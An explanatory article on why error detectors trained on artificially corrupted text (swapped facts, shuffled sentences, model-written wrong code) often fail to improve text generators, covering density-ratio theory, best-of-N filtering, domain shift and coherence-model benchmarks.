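# Why detectors that recognise artificially corrupted text may fail to improve text generation

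## Detectors, artificial errors and guided generation

A text generator is a model that writes text, such as a summary of an article, an answer to a question or a line of code. A detector is a model that scores how likely a text, or each word or step in it, is to be faulty. Researchers build detectors partly to improve generators, by discarding bad outputs, repairing them, or training the generator to avoid them. Training a detector requires faulty examples, known as negatives, and the easiest way to get them is to damage good text. Errors added to good text by a rule, or by a model told to add them, are called synthetic corruptions. Detectors trained on these errors are often very good at spotting new corruptions of the same kind, but often do little to improve the generator.

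In *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models*, Cao, Dong and colleagues (2020) trained a model to correct artificial errors in news summaries. They took the reference summaries that accompany CNN and Daily Mail articles and swapped one name, number, date or pronoun for another. In a summary of a story about illness on a cruise ship, for example, 100 sick passengers and crew became 95, a figure from elsewhere in the article. The corrector also works as a detector if any edit it makes is counted as a flag. It flagged 95% of the corrupted summaries it had not seen in training. But when it was run on 503 summaries written by real summarisation models, it flagged only 19 of the 62 that contained errors.

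### Making errors on purpose

Instead of damaging good text, one can have people mark the mistakes in machine-written text. For *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) tried this with crowd workers, but the workers' labels disagreed too much to be usable. The researchers then marked 1,434 examples themselves and kept them for development and testing. For training, they wrote a program that alters sentences from news articles. It produced 1,003,355 examples, about half of them faulty, at almost no cost.

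The program also records which words it changed, so each label comes with an exact position. Human readers find it harder to mark exact positions. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) both marked the same 50 summaries by hand and agreed on which words were wrong 74% of the time.

Labels created automatically by corrupting text rest on the assumption that the original text was sound. This assumption often fails in XSum, a collection of BBC articles whose opening sentences serve as the summaries. Goyal and Durrett cite an estimate that 75% of these reference summaries are noisy or unsupported by the article.

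The way text is corrupted depends on the kind of fault a detector is meant to catch. For coherence, the usual method is to shuffle sentences. *Rethinking Coherence Modeling* (2020) follows the standard set-up, in which a model has to tell each original Wall Street Journal article from 20 random reorderings of its sentences. A variant reverses the sentence order.

To create factual errors, Kryściński and colleagues swapped names ("Charlton coach Guy Luzon" became "Charlton coach Bordeaux"), numbers (a $12.6 million lien became one of $3.45 million) and pronouns. They also added or removed negation, for example changing "was predicted" to "wasn't predicted" in a sentence about snow in Atlanta. They chose these changes to resemble the errors they had found when studying summarisers of the time.

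A cruder method replaces words with random words from the vocabulary, producing sentences like "the cat sat on the parliament". It works on any text and needs no knowledge of names or grammar. The method is common in work on the blank-filling generators described below, but Meshchaninov, Shibaev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Guided Star-Shaped Masked Diffusion* that such errors are much easier to spot than the plausible ones a generator makes.

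The newest way to create artificial errors is to ask a strong language model for them. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) does this for code completion, where a model fills a gap in a program. The team gave three OpenAI models about 400,000 gaps with known correct fillings and requested plausible wrong fillings of four types: an invented method name, a fake argument, an undefined variable, and an import of something that does not exist. About 2.5 million wrong fillings remained after the team discarded malformed replies. The team used three models because each had visible habits. One overused a certain style of verb, for example, and another invented decorators, a kind of code annotation.

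A detector could learn to recognise the stylistic habits of the model that wrote the errors rather than what makes them errors. *HalluPeer* (2026), a study of false statements in scientific peer reviews, tested for this. Detectors trained on errors from one language model did about as well on errors from two others, so these detectors were not relying on the first model's habits.

Goyal and Durrett also tested creating artificial errors with a paraphrasing model. The model rewrites a good summary, and they keep its tenth-best output, on the theory that lower-ranked outputs are more likely to contain the kinds of errors that generators make. They then count any new information in that output as an error.

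None of this removes the trade-off between artificial and natural errors. *HAD* (2025), which presents a family of detectors trained largely on artificial errors, lists as a limitation that such errors are easy to produce in large numbers but cannot capture the full variety of natural ones, which are costly to label.

### Two kinds of generator

Nearly all production language models are autoregressive, meaning that they write from left to right, as *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes. Given "The museum opened in", the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, a token, which may be part of a word), picks one, say "1987", adds it to the text and repeats. It bases each choice only on the text so far. If the museum actually opened in 1978, plain generation has no step for correcting the year, and the following sentences build on the error.

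A masked diffusion language model starts from a row of blanks. At each step it predicts all the missing words at once, keeps some, usually those with the highest probability, and leaves the rest blank for the next step. It learns to do this from ordinary text with a random share of the words hidden. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) names LLaDA and Dream as leading examples. They often generate a long text in blocks, filling in one block before starting the next.

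Filling several blanks in one step is fast, but it can produce words that don't fit together. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "she sell". Suppose two blanks are equally likely to hold "she sells" or "they sell". Then "she" and "they" each have probability one half in the first blank, as do "sells" and "sell" in the second. A model that fills both blanks in the same step draws each word independently, so half the time the pair does not agree. A left-to-right model avoids this because it chooses the verb based on the pronoun it has already written.

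Plain masked diffusion cannot correct a wrong word once it has written it. In training, every visible word comes from the original text and is therefore right, so the model gets no practice at changing one. During generation it copies visible words forward unchanged. The usual solution is remasking, which turns some of the written words back into blanks and predicts them again with more of the surrounding text in place. A detector is an obvious way to choose which words to remask.

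A method related to masked diffusion starts from random words instead of blanks and can change any word at any step. Google's Gemma Diffusion works this way.

### How a detector can guide a generator

Guidance here means any use of a detector's scores to change what a generator produces, whether at generation time or in training.

The simplest form of guided generation is best-of-N, which draws N outputs for the same request and keeps the one the detector scores highest for soundness. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) traces the standard version to Cobbe and colleagues, who sampled many solutions to a mathematics problem and ranked them with a learned checker. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes how quality typically rises with N and then falls, as the search finds outputs that score well but are not good.

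Rejection uses a cut-off instead of a ranking. The system discards any output whose fault score is above the cut-off, then generates another or returns nothing. Some versions score unfinished outputs and abandon the weak ones to save computing time.

A detector that scores individual words can determine which ones are rewritten. In Meshchaninov and colleagues' sampler, the diffusion model writes a complete draft, the detector scores every word, and the sampler turns likely errors back into blanks for the model to refill. The number of blanks follows a fixed schedule, so if the detector ranks the words badly, the model rewrites good words instead of errors.

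Diffusion models allow a more continuous kind of steering as well, called classifier-based guidance. Kuleshov and colleagues set it out with a formula that, for a detector, comes to this (up to a constant):

log p(next draft | sound) = log p(next draft) + γ × log p(sound | next draft)

The first term on the right is the generator's score for the text, and the second is the detector's score, weighted by γ. When γ is zero the detector has no influence, and when γ is high the generator will produce unnatural text if the detector scores it well.

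Detectors can also guide a generator during training. In reinforcement learning, a generator's outputs are scored and it learns to produce more like those that scored well, so a detector can reward sound text or penalise faulty text. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) does this for small models that reason in steps, using a checker to score each step. Rewarding only the final answer had made unsupported steps more of a problem in these models, even in reasoning that ended correctly.

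A detector can also be used to clean training data. Goyal and Durrett used one to flag errors in XSum's reference summaries, then had the summariser skip the flagged words during training so that it would not learn to imitate them. Their detector was trained on human labels, so its success is no evidence that a detector trained on artificial errors would work.

### Scoring the detector

Held-out accuracy is the share of correct verdicts on unseen examples made by the same procedure as the training data. Cao and colleagues' detector scored 84%. It flagged 95% of the damaged summaries, but also about 26% of the undamaged ones. Its verdicts on the 503 real summaries were as follows:

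| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty summaries | 19 | 43 | 62 |
| Sound summaries | 39 | 402 | 441 |
| Total | 58 | 445 | 503 |

Plain accuracy is (19 + 402) / 503, or 84%, the same as on the artificial test. But most of the summaries are sound, so a detector that passed every summary would score higher, at 88%.

Recall is the share of real faults that the detector flags, here 19 of 62, or 31%. Precision is the share of flags that point to a real fault, 19 of 58, or 33%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on faulty texts (31%) and on sound ones (91%), which gives 61%. Cao and colleagues report 66%, which does not match their counts. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, use balanced accuracy for this kind of imbalanced data because a detector that labels every text the same way scores 50% however rare the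 faults are.

A detector can have high recall but low precision. *HalluPeer* reports that a detector trained only on artificial errors found all 20 genuine errors in a set of 1,161 real peer reviews. This is a success for training on artificial errors, but the detector also had a false alarm rate of 22.1%. If each genuine error is in a separate review, the detector would wrongly flag roughly 250 sound reviews, and only about one flag in fourteen would be right. Such a detector could be useful for choosing what a person should reread, but much less useful for deleting text automatically.

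Most detectors give a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for flagging an error. Tang and colleagues found that the best threshold differed between two collections of news summaries for every detector they examined, so a single threshold would probably work badly on one of them. A threshold that suits artificial errors may also be wrong for a generator's output. This may have happened in Cao and colleagues' study, where the false-alarm rate fell from 26% on the artificial test to 9% on real summaries. The model was less likely to edit anything in the real summaries, but the counts alone do not show how much of the lost recall comes from that.

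AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty text gets a higher fault score than a randomly chosen sound one. Suppose three faulty texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two sound ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The faulty text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%, compared with 50% for chance. A detector with a high AUROC but poor balanced accuracy ranks texts well and has its threshold in the wrong place, which is much easier to fix than poor ranking.

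### Three measurements

All these measures describe the detector, and each can be calculated on artificial errors or on real ones. The effect on the generator's output is a third, separate measurement. Cao and colleagues' experiment includes all three.

The detector's accuracy on artificial corruptions was 84%, but its balanced accuracy on errors the generator makes in ordinary use was 61%. The edits repaired 11 of the 62 faulty summaries and broke 5 of the 441 sound ones, so the number of faulty summaries fell to 56.

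Correctly flagging an error did not guarantee a repair. One generated summary of an article about an attack that killed 147 people said that "147 people, including 142 students" were in critical condition. The article gave the number as 19. The corrector caught the mistake and changed 147 to 19 but left the number of students unchanged, so the summary then reported 142 students among 19 people.

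## Why accuracy on corruptions does not settle the effect on output

Cao and colleagues' corrector did well on artificial errors but much worse on real ones, and it improved the summaries only slightly. A short calculation shows why success on artificial errors does not predict the other two results.

### What a detector learns

Let p(x) be the probability of a text x among real texts, q(x) its probability among corrupted texts, and g(x) the probability that the generator writes it. Suppose a detector sees equal numbers of real and corrupted texts in training and has to tell them apart. The best possible detector gives x this probability of being real:

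D(x) = p(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

Dividing by the probability that x is corrupted, 1 − D(x), and taking the logarithm gives the detector's score:

log [D(x) / (1 − D(x))] = log [p(x) / q(x)]

A text scores highly if it is much more common among real texts than among corrupted ones.

Correcting the generator requires a different ratio, p/g, where p is a text's probability in real writing and g is its probability under the generator. If the generator writes a text twice as often as it occurs in real writing, a system should keep only half of those outputs. In general, it should weight each output by p/g, because g × p/g = p. Grover, Song and colleagues (2019) did this for image generators in *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting*. They trained a classifier to tell real images from generated ones, then weighted the generated images by the estimate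 of p/g they derived from its output.

The two ratios are related as follows:

log (p/q) = log (p/g) + log (g/q)

The detector learns log (p/q), but correcting the generator requires log (p/g). The difference between them, log (g/q), compares the generator with the corruption procedure. Held-out accuracy cannot measure this difference because the held-out texts all come from p and q. If a developer replaces the generator with a different one, the required correction changes while the detector's held-out accuracy stays the same.

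How often a checker catches wrong answers can depend heavily on which generator wrote them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect checkers, describes one that judged answers without seeing a reference solution. It rejected 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger one's.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the density-ratio result in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. Their detectors score image captions and learn from pairs, each made up of a real caption and a damaged one. In one pair, the damaged copy differs from the original only in calling a red fence blue. The ideal score is again the log of p/q, up to scaling and a constant. It therefore ranks a generator's captions by how unlike a damaged caption each one looks, and has no term for how wrong the caption is. (The proof leaves out the one comparison in eight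 that sets a caption against its own damaged copy.)

The extra term does no harm if it is the same for everything the generator writes, because adding a constant to every score does not change their ranking. The term is constant when the corruptions include the generator's typical outputs in the right proportions, even if most of the corruptions are other kinds of text.

### A worked example

Suppose every text is either good, plausible but wrong, or garbage, in these proportions:

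| | Good | Plausible but wrong | Garbage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real text (p) | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Corruptions (q) | 2% | 0.1% | 97.9% |
| Generator (g) | 60% | 40% | 0% |

The best detector labels a text as real if it is more common in the real text distribution p than in the corruption distribution q. It accepts good texts and plausible but wrong ones, and flags garbage. It is correct on all the real text and 97.9% of the corruptions, for an average accuracy of 98.95%. But the generator never writes garbage, so the detector flags none of its output. On that output, the detector's recall on errors is zero and its balanced accuracy is 50%.

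The detector's scores are no more useful than its verdicts. Good text has a p/q of 0.95/0.02 = 47.5, and plausible-but-wrong text has 0.05/0.001 = 50. The wrong text scores higher because the corruption procedure almost never produces it. Weighting the generator's output by these scores gives good text a weight of 0.60 × 47.5 = 28.5 and wrong text a weight of 0.40 × 50 = 20. The share of good text therefore falls from 60% to 28.5/48.5, or 58.8%.

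The ratio p/g is 0.95/0.60 = 1.58 for good text and 0.05/0.40 = 0.125 for plausible-but-wrong text. Weighting the generator's output by this ratio raises the good share from 60% to 95%. The share goes no higher because the weighting matches the output to real text, 5% of which is wrong.

If the corruptions change slightly, so that 1.26% are good, 0.84% are plausible but wrong and 97.9% are still garbage, the non-garbage part has the generator's own 60:40 mix. The best detector classifies text as before, with the same 98.95% accuracy, but weighting by its scores now raises the good share to 95%, exactly as weighting by p/g does. Two detectors with identical held-out accuracy can therefore have very different effects on output because of a difference in the makeup of 2.1% of the corruptions.

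Grover and colleagues derive a condition for when reweighting helps. They measure the distance between real text and the generator's by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log (p/g) over real text. Weights w reduce this distance exactly when

average of log w over real text > log of the average of w over the generator's text

For the detector in the table, the left side is 3.86 and the right side is 3.88, so its weights move the generator slightly further from real text. The check needs samples from the generator, and a test on corruptions does not include them.

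Li and colleagues sorted their damaged captions by how easily CLIP, a model that matches images with text, could detect the damage. They trained one detector on the quarter where the damage was easiest to detect and another on the quarter where it was hardest. On a general benchmark of human preferences, the first detector scored 59.7% and the second 60.3%. On a test of judging hallucinations, which are statements that the image does not support, the first scored 72.0% and the second 78.4%.

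Research on reward models, which learn to score outputs from comparisons between better and worse ones, supports the same conclusion. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the generator trained with it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks usually contain other models' outputs, whereas during training the reward model scores only the current generator's outputs. The choice of test prompts matters too. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on a public benchmark was much worse than accuracy on the training prompts at predicting which reward model would help most, and its correlation with the benefit was even negative. These reward models did not learn from synthetic corruptions, so the results support the general point about where to measure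 accuracy but not the specific claim about artificial errors.

### How missed errors limit filtering

Rejection uses only the detector's verdicts, so its effect follows from three numbers: the generator's error rate e, the detector's recall r and its false-alarm rate f. Of all outputs, a share e(1 − r) are faulty and get through, and a share (1 − e)(1 − f) are sound and get through. The error rate after filtering is therefore

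e(1 − r) / [e(1 − r) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Take a generator that is wrong 30% of the time and a detector that wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs:

| Recall on the generator's own errors | Error rate after filtering |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2.2% |
| 23% | 25.8% |
| 5% | 30% |

In the last row, the detector flags faulty and sound outputs equally often, so filtering discards 5% of all outputs and leaves the share of faulty ones unchanged. If recall fell below the false-alarm rate, filtering would make the output worse.

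The middle row shows what can happen when the corruptions leave out most kinds of error. Suppose one in five of the generator's errors is of a kind included in the corruptions, and the detector catches 95% of those but flags the other four in five only 5% of the time, the same rate as for sound text. Its overall recall is then 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 5% = 23%. Its recall on held-out corruptions of the same kinds would still be 95%.

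By the same formula, filtering with Cao and colleagues' corrector would have cut the error rate of the real summaries from 12.3% to 9.7%. If its recall on real errors had matched the 95% it reached on artificial ones, with the same false alarms, the rate would have fallen below 1%.

Generating more outputs does not remove this limit. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) study systems that keep generating until an output passes a check, such as a set of tests for a program. They show that the chance of the accepted output being faulty stays the same however many attempts the system makes, so accuracy has a ceiling. On two sets of programming problems, weaker models also produced more wrong programs that passed the tests. When the researchers penalised wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

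### What learning theory guarantees

Machine-learning theory has a well-known result on moving a classifier from one kind of data to another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) prove it in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They call the training data the source and the data met in use the target. Leaving out a term for the limited number of samples, which shrinks as the samples grow, the bound is

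target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The quantity ½d measures how much the source and target inputs differ for the kind of classifier in use. Any two such classifiers disagree on some fraction of the source inputs and some fraction of the target inputs, and ½d is the largest gap between these fractions that any pair can produce. Developers can estimate it without labels. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that a single classifier of this kind can achieve. If λ is large, no single classifier does well on both sets, so training on the source cannot be expected to produce a good classifier for the target.

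In the worked example, the source is half real text and half corruptions, and the target is the generator's output, labelled good or wrong. The detector's source error is 1.05%. Garbage makes up 48.95% of the source and none of the target, which is the largest difference available, so ½d is 48.95%. A stricter detector that flags both garbage and plausible-but-wrong text makes no mistakes on the generator's output and is wrong on 3.5% of the source, so λ is 3.5%. The bound is therefore 53.5%, while the original detector's actual error on the generator's output is 40%.

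An error bound of 53.5% is useless, since tossing a coin would be wrong only half the time. The bound only limits how high the error can be, so a high value does not prove that a detector will fail. A low value would be reassuring, but calculating it requires λ, which depends on the target labels. Without labelled examples of the generator's errors, a developer has to assume that λ is small.

Even a tight bound would cover only the second of the three measurements, accuracy on the generator's own errors. It limits the detector's average error, but a detector with a low average error can still be wrong about the few outputs it scores highest, which are the ones best-of-N picks.

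Anyone choosing between the two detectors in this example by held-out accuracy would pick the useless one, which scores 98.95%, over the stricter one, which scores 96.5% but is perfect on the generator's output. The stricter detector scores lower because it flags the 5% of real text that is wrong, while the artificial test labels all real text as sound. XSum's unsupported reference summaries would cause the same problem.

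### When the classes are too easy to separate

The argument so far assumes the best possible detector, which gives the exact value of p/q. Real detectors estimate this ratio from samples, and the estimate can be very poor when the two classes are easy to tell apart. In *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call this the density-chasm problem. They found that it appears when the KL divergence between the two classes exceeds about 20 nats, at which point a typical real text is e^20, or about 500 million, times as probable among real texts as among corrupted ones.

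The usual training loss for a real text with score s is log(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose the correct score is 20 but the detector gives 10. The loss is already only 0.00005, so training does little to correct the score. But the error makes the text's weight about 22,000 times too small. Accuracy does not reveal this error, because the detector classifies the text as real at either score.

Rhodes and colleagues show the effect in a simple case. They drew 10,000 samples from each of two bell curves with the same centre, one a million times narrower than the other. Their classifier had a single adjustable number and could represent the true ratio of the two densities exactly. The estimate was still far off, and poor optimisation was not the cause, because they searched for the best setting directly. Over the range they tested, reducing the error by a constant amount took exponentially more data. *Distributional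 Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) also warns that classifier-based estimates can be badly biased when the two sets hardly overlap.

Text with random words in it can easily reach this point. If the vocabulary has 50,000 words and about 20 of them fit a given position, a random replacement can add up to about log(50,000/20), or 8 nats. By this rough estimate, three random words would be enough to pass 20 nats.

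Rhodes and colleagues' remedy is to put intermediate sets between the two extremes and train a classifier for each neighbouring pair. With two intermediate sets, m₁ and m₂, the ratio becomes

p/q = (p/m₁) × (m₁/m₂) × (m₂/q)

Each factor compares two similar sets, which are harder for a classifier to tell apart, so it estimates the ratio better. For data such as text, the paper suggests building the intermediate sets by replacing more and more parts of an example from one set with parts from the other. This approach gave much better estimates in its experiments. However, the result is still an estimate of p/q, so the difference between the corruptions and the generator's output, log(g/q), remains.

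### Training on the generator's own text

The simplest way to remove log (g/q) is to use the generator's own outputs as the negatives, which makes q = g and the term zero. Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) did this in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*. They considered making negatives by slightly altering real text, but judged this "hardly useful" for a model that has to write from scratch.

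Their generator was a left-to-right language model trained on news or books. Given 120 tokens of a real text, it wrote the next 40. A detector then learned to tell these continuations from the real ones. The combined model is

P(x) ∝ g(x) × exp(−E(x))

where E(x), called the energy, is the detector's score with the sign reversed. It is "residual" because the detector only has to learn what the generator gets wrong. With enough data and a flexible enough detector, −E(x) equals log (p/g) and the combined model matches real text exactly. To produce text, the system draws many continuations from the generator and picks one at random, favouring those with low energy.

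The output improved on both perplexity and human judgement. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, fell from 17.6 to 14.6 on news (lower is better). A single language model with more parameters than the generator and detector combined reached 15.7. When people compared continuations of 333 news passages, they preferred the combined model's to the plain generator's 56% of the time, or 59% with a larger detector. These gains are modest for a method that drew 10,000 continuations to produce each one.

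*Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues, 2020), a longer account by the same group, reports the opposite result to Cao and colleagues'. Detectors of this type improved the generator but failed on artificial errors. They rated blocks of random text as more human than real text. On average, they also rated a real passage as more human after some of its words were replaced or neighbouring words were swapped. The researchers attribute this to the detector having learned the typical features of machine-written text, which random text lacks. This does no harm in use because the generator almost never writes such text, but a developer who tested these detectors on random word changes would have rejected them.

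Training on a generator's outputs also makes the detector specific to that generator and its subject matter. One detector was 92% accurate on continuations of books but only 59% accurate on continuations of Wikipedia articles. The Wikipedia continuations came from a generator of the same type that had been trained on Wikipedia. Training the detector on several collections of text together made it much more robust.

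Deng and colleagues also point out that the combined model can only choose among texts the generator writes. If the generator is poor, the detector can tell its texts from real ones by obvious flaws and learns little else. The system then also needs an impractical number of samples to find a good one.

Later systems have reused the design. *Energy-Based Diffusion Language Models for Text Generation* (2024) adds a residual energy to each step of a diffusion model, to deal with the mismatched words that come from filling several blanks independently. According to the survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), the system draws several complete drafts at each step, scores them and picks one with a probability that depends on its energy. The energy can come from a detector or from an existing left-to-right language model, which needs no negative examples. Other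 researchers have trained detectors on a diffusion model's own errors.

A detector trained with the generator's outputs as negatives may learn to favour text that resembles human writing, whether or not it is accurate. Li and colleagues trained a detector to prefer human captions to a generator's captions of the same images. It picked captions with more hallucinations in every best-of-N test they ran. The human and machine captions differed in length and style as well as accuracy, so the detector could have learned any of these differences.

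Li and colleagues reduced errors in generated captions by training a detector on the generator's own outputs, after detectors trained on damaged captions had brought no improvement. They used an automatic check for objects that a caption mentions but the image does not contain to label outputs as right or wrong, and trained the detector on 3,462 pairs. When the detector chose the best of N captions, the share with such objects was 5.1 percentage points lower than in the generator's default output. On one of the standard benchmarks, however, the new detector scored 61.5%, below the 66.9% and 68.2% of two detectors trained on damaged captions. The same automatic check supplied the training labels and measured the result, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of mistake.

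### Five explanations

The calculations show that a detector can be accurate on corruptions and still useless for guidance. When this happens in an experiment, the five main explanations are distribution shift, a coverage gap, traces of the corruption procedure that reveal which text was corrupted, pressure from searching for high scores, and a generator or guidance method that cannot produce better text. More than one can apply.

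Distribution shift is any difference between the texts a detector was trained on and the texts it is used on. A detector trained on corrupted news articles may be used on machine-written summaries, which have different sentence lengths, vocabulary and subjects. It may then miss a swapped name that it would have caught in an article, or flag correct sentences because they differ from its training texts.

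A coverage gap is a form of distribution shift in which the generator makes kinds of error that the corruptions do not include. For example, a detector trained on swapped names and numbers has no training examples of summaries that combine two true facts to imply something false. Distribution shift can also occur without a coverage gap, when the corruptions include every kind of error but in the wrong proportions or in the wrong sort of text.

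Coverage gaps and distribution shift lead to different patterns of mistakes. In the earlier example, recall was 23% purely because of a coverage gap. The detector still caught 95% of the familiar errors but almost none of the others. Distribution shift alone could produce the same 23% by lowering recall on every kind of error. Putting the same corruptions into text written by the generator may help with shift, but closing a coverage gap requires new kinds of negatives. Reweighting the existing negatives cannot close it, because they contain no examples of the missing errors.

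*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write tests that reject faulty software repairs, using both planted bugs and the model's own failed repairs. The trained model's tests rejected 91% of bugs planted by familiar rules, 84% of those planted by new rules, 79% of those written by an unfamiliar model and 74% of natural errors from other generators. The decline is gradual, and 74% is still useful, so training that includes artificial errors can carry over to natural ones.

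Corrupting text can leave telltale traces, which are features unrelated to the error itself. For example, a replaced ending may be shorter than the original. The detector can then score well by detecting these traces, which the generator's errors lack. Li and colleagues trained one detector using only captions of other images as negatives. It reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse on a benchmark than the same model without this training, which they attribute to shortcuts based on length and style. A detector trained on their more careful corruptions, which kept the length the same in two-thirds of pairs, was still sensitive to length.

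Searching for high scores makes a detector's mistakes matter more. The detector in the worked example gives wrong text a score of 50 and good text 47.5, and weighting by those scores lowers the share of good output by just over one percentage point. But best-of-N always keeps the highest-scoring text, so it returns a wrong text whenever any of the N is wrong. With N = 4, the result is good only if all four texts are good, which has a probability of 0.6⁴, or about 13%.

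*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) argues that when best-of-N is used to collect training examples, increasing N turns sampling into a search for outputs that the checker wrongly passes. Suppose a generator cannot solve a certain problem, and the checker wrongly passes 2% of its answers. With 64 answers, the chance that at least one passes is 73%.

The problem also affects fairly good scorers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that pushing too hard for a high score eventually lowered true quality, both with best-of-N and with reinforcement learning. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) relates the attainable quality to the amount of data used to train the reward model and the strength of the search.

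Finally, even an accurate detector may not improve the output, because best-of-N cannot return a good answer if all N are bad. After training, Mohsin and colleagues' model produced at least one correct repair in eight attempts for 60.7% of the software problems, and used its own tests to select a correct one for 50.5%. Perfect selection would therefore have added about ten percentage points and left 39.3% of the problems unsolved.

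A generator that rewrites a flagged error may replace it with another, as Cao and colleagues' corrector did in the summary about the attack. Oracle guidance, which uses true labels in place of the detector, shows how much a perfect detector could improve the output. In Li and colleagues' captioning tests, oracle guidance reduced hallucinations substantially, but detectors trained on damaged captions did not. The generator could produce better captions, but those detectors failed to select them.

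## Coherence models trained on shuffled and altered documents

A text is coherent when its sentences connect into a whole that a reader can follow. Coherence models score texts for this property, and one of their main purposes is to judge and rank machine-written text. Most learn from shuffled documents.

### The sentence-order test

Barzilay and Lapata (2008), in *Modeling Local Coherence*, introduced the test that most later work uses. For each document, they made as many as 20 copies with the sentences in random order and checked whether a model scored the original above each copy. Accuracy is the share of pairs of original and copy that the model ranks correctly, so guessing scores 50%.

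Their own model tracked the people and things that a text mentions. It built a grid with a row for each sentence and a column for each person or thing, and recorded in each cell whether the sentence used it as subject, as object, in some other role or not at all. In their example, a six-sentence summary of the antitrust case against Microsoft, the company appears in five sentences, usually as the subject, while "markets" appears in only one. The model then learned which changes in these entries from one sentence to the next are typical of texts in their original order.

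Barzilay and Lapata's coherence model correctly ranked 87.2% of pairs of original and shuffled documents for news stories about earthquakes, and 90.4% for reports of aviation accidents. When they trained it on one collection and tested it on the other, accuracy fell to between 67% and 70%. The corruption was the same in both collections, so the drop reflects distribution shift, not a type of corruption missing from the training data.

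Barzilay and Lapata acknowledged that shuffled documents only partly reproduce the faults of machine-written text, so they ran a separate experiment on summaries that 177 volunteers had rated for coherence. They trained new models on summaries, and the best ranked 83.8% of pairs correctly. An older method, which scores a text by how similar in meaning its neighbouring sentences are, was 81.0% and 87.3% accurate on the two shuffled collections but 52.5% on the summaries. Its accuracy on summaries was low partly because poor summaries often repeated themselves, and repeated sentences are very similar in meaning.

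### Five models on real text

*Modeling Local Coherence* used different models for shuffled documents and for summaries. *Rethinking Coherence Modeling* instead took five models trained on shuffled Wall Street Journal articles and applied them directly to machine translations and summaries, which were also news.

Three of the five are versions of Barzilay and Lapata's grid: the original with improvements, a neural network that reads the grid, and a neural network that also uses information about the words. The fourth, from *A Cross-Domain Transferable Neural Coherence Model* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2019), scores only pairs of neighbouring sentences. Its negative examples pair a sentence with another from the same document, so that a change of subject or style does not reveal which pairs are negative. The fifth, the unified model, combines grammar, relations between sentences and topic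 structure.

In the translation test, each model scored a human translation and a machine translation of the same news article. It should have scored the human translation higher, because people in a separate study strongly agreed that the human translations were more coherent. The summary test measured how closely each model's rankings matched people's, using a score that corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when the match is perfect.

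| Model | Accuracy on shuffled articles | Accuracy on translations | Agreement on rewritten summaries | Agreement on extracted summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity grid | 81.6% | 51.8% | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Neural grid | 84.4% | 54.8% | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Neural grid with words | 88.5% | 49.3% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Transferable | 91.8% | 48.7% | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Unified | 93.2% | 43.4% | 0.68 | 0.35 |

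(Rewritten summaries use new wording, while extracted ones consist of sentences copied from the source.)

The order of the models almost reverses between the first two columns, with a rank correlation of −0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. Accuracy on shuffled articles also has a negative rank correlation with agreement on extracted summaries (−0.7) and on rewritten ones (about −0.6). With only five models, though, a correlation as strong as −0.9 in either direction would arise by chance about one time in twelve, and the ratings of rewritten summaries covered only ten articles. When people ranked machine translations against each other, all five models agreed with them about equally well, at 0.76 to 0.80. The results show that a good score on shuffled articles did not predict usefulness, but they are too few to show that a better score makes a model worse.

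The translation results are probably due to the training data. Shuffling leaves every sentence intact, so it gives a model no examples of faults inside a sentence. Translation systems at the time mostly worked one sentence at a time, so the human and machine versions of an article have their sentences in the same order, and the faults are inside the sentences. One machine translation of a story about protests in Ethiopia reads "Several protesters have taken deadly weapons coup in the conflict with police", where the human version says that police fatally shot scores of protesters.

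Models trained on reordered sentences can still produce scores that reflect people's judgements of human writing. Xu and colleagues found a statistically significant link between their model's scores and the flags that mark Wikipedia articles as needing a rewrite.

*Rethinking Coherence Modeling* also retrained the five models on 28,985 pairs of human and machine translations from earlier years. Training on these real errors raised the unified model's accuracy from 43.4% to 77.4%. The transferable model and the grid with words gained eight or nine points, and the other two grids got slightly worse. Part of the unified model's gain may come from recognising machine translation in general, because its agreement with people's rankings of machine translations rose only from 0.78 to 0.83.

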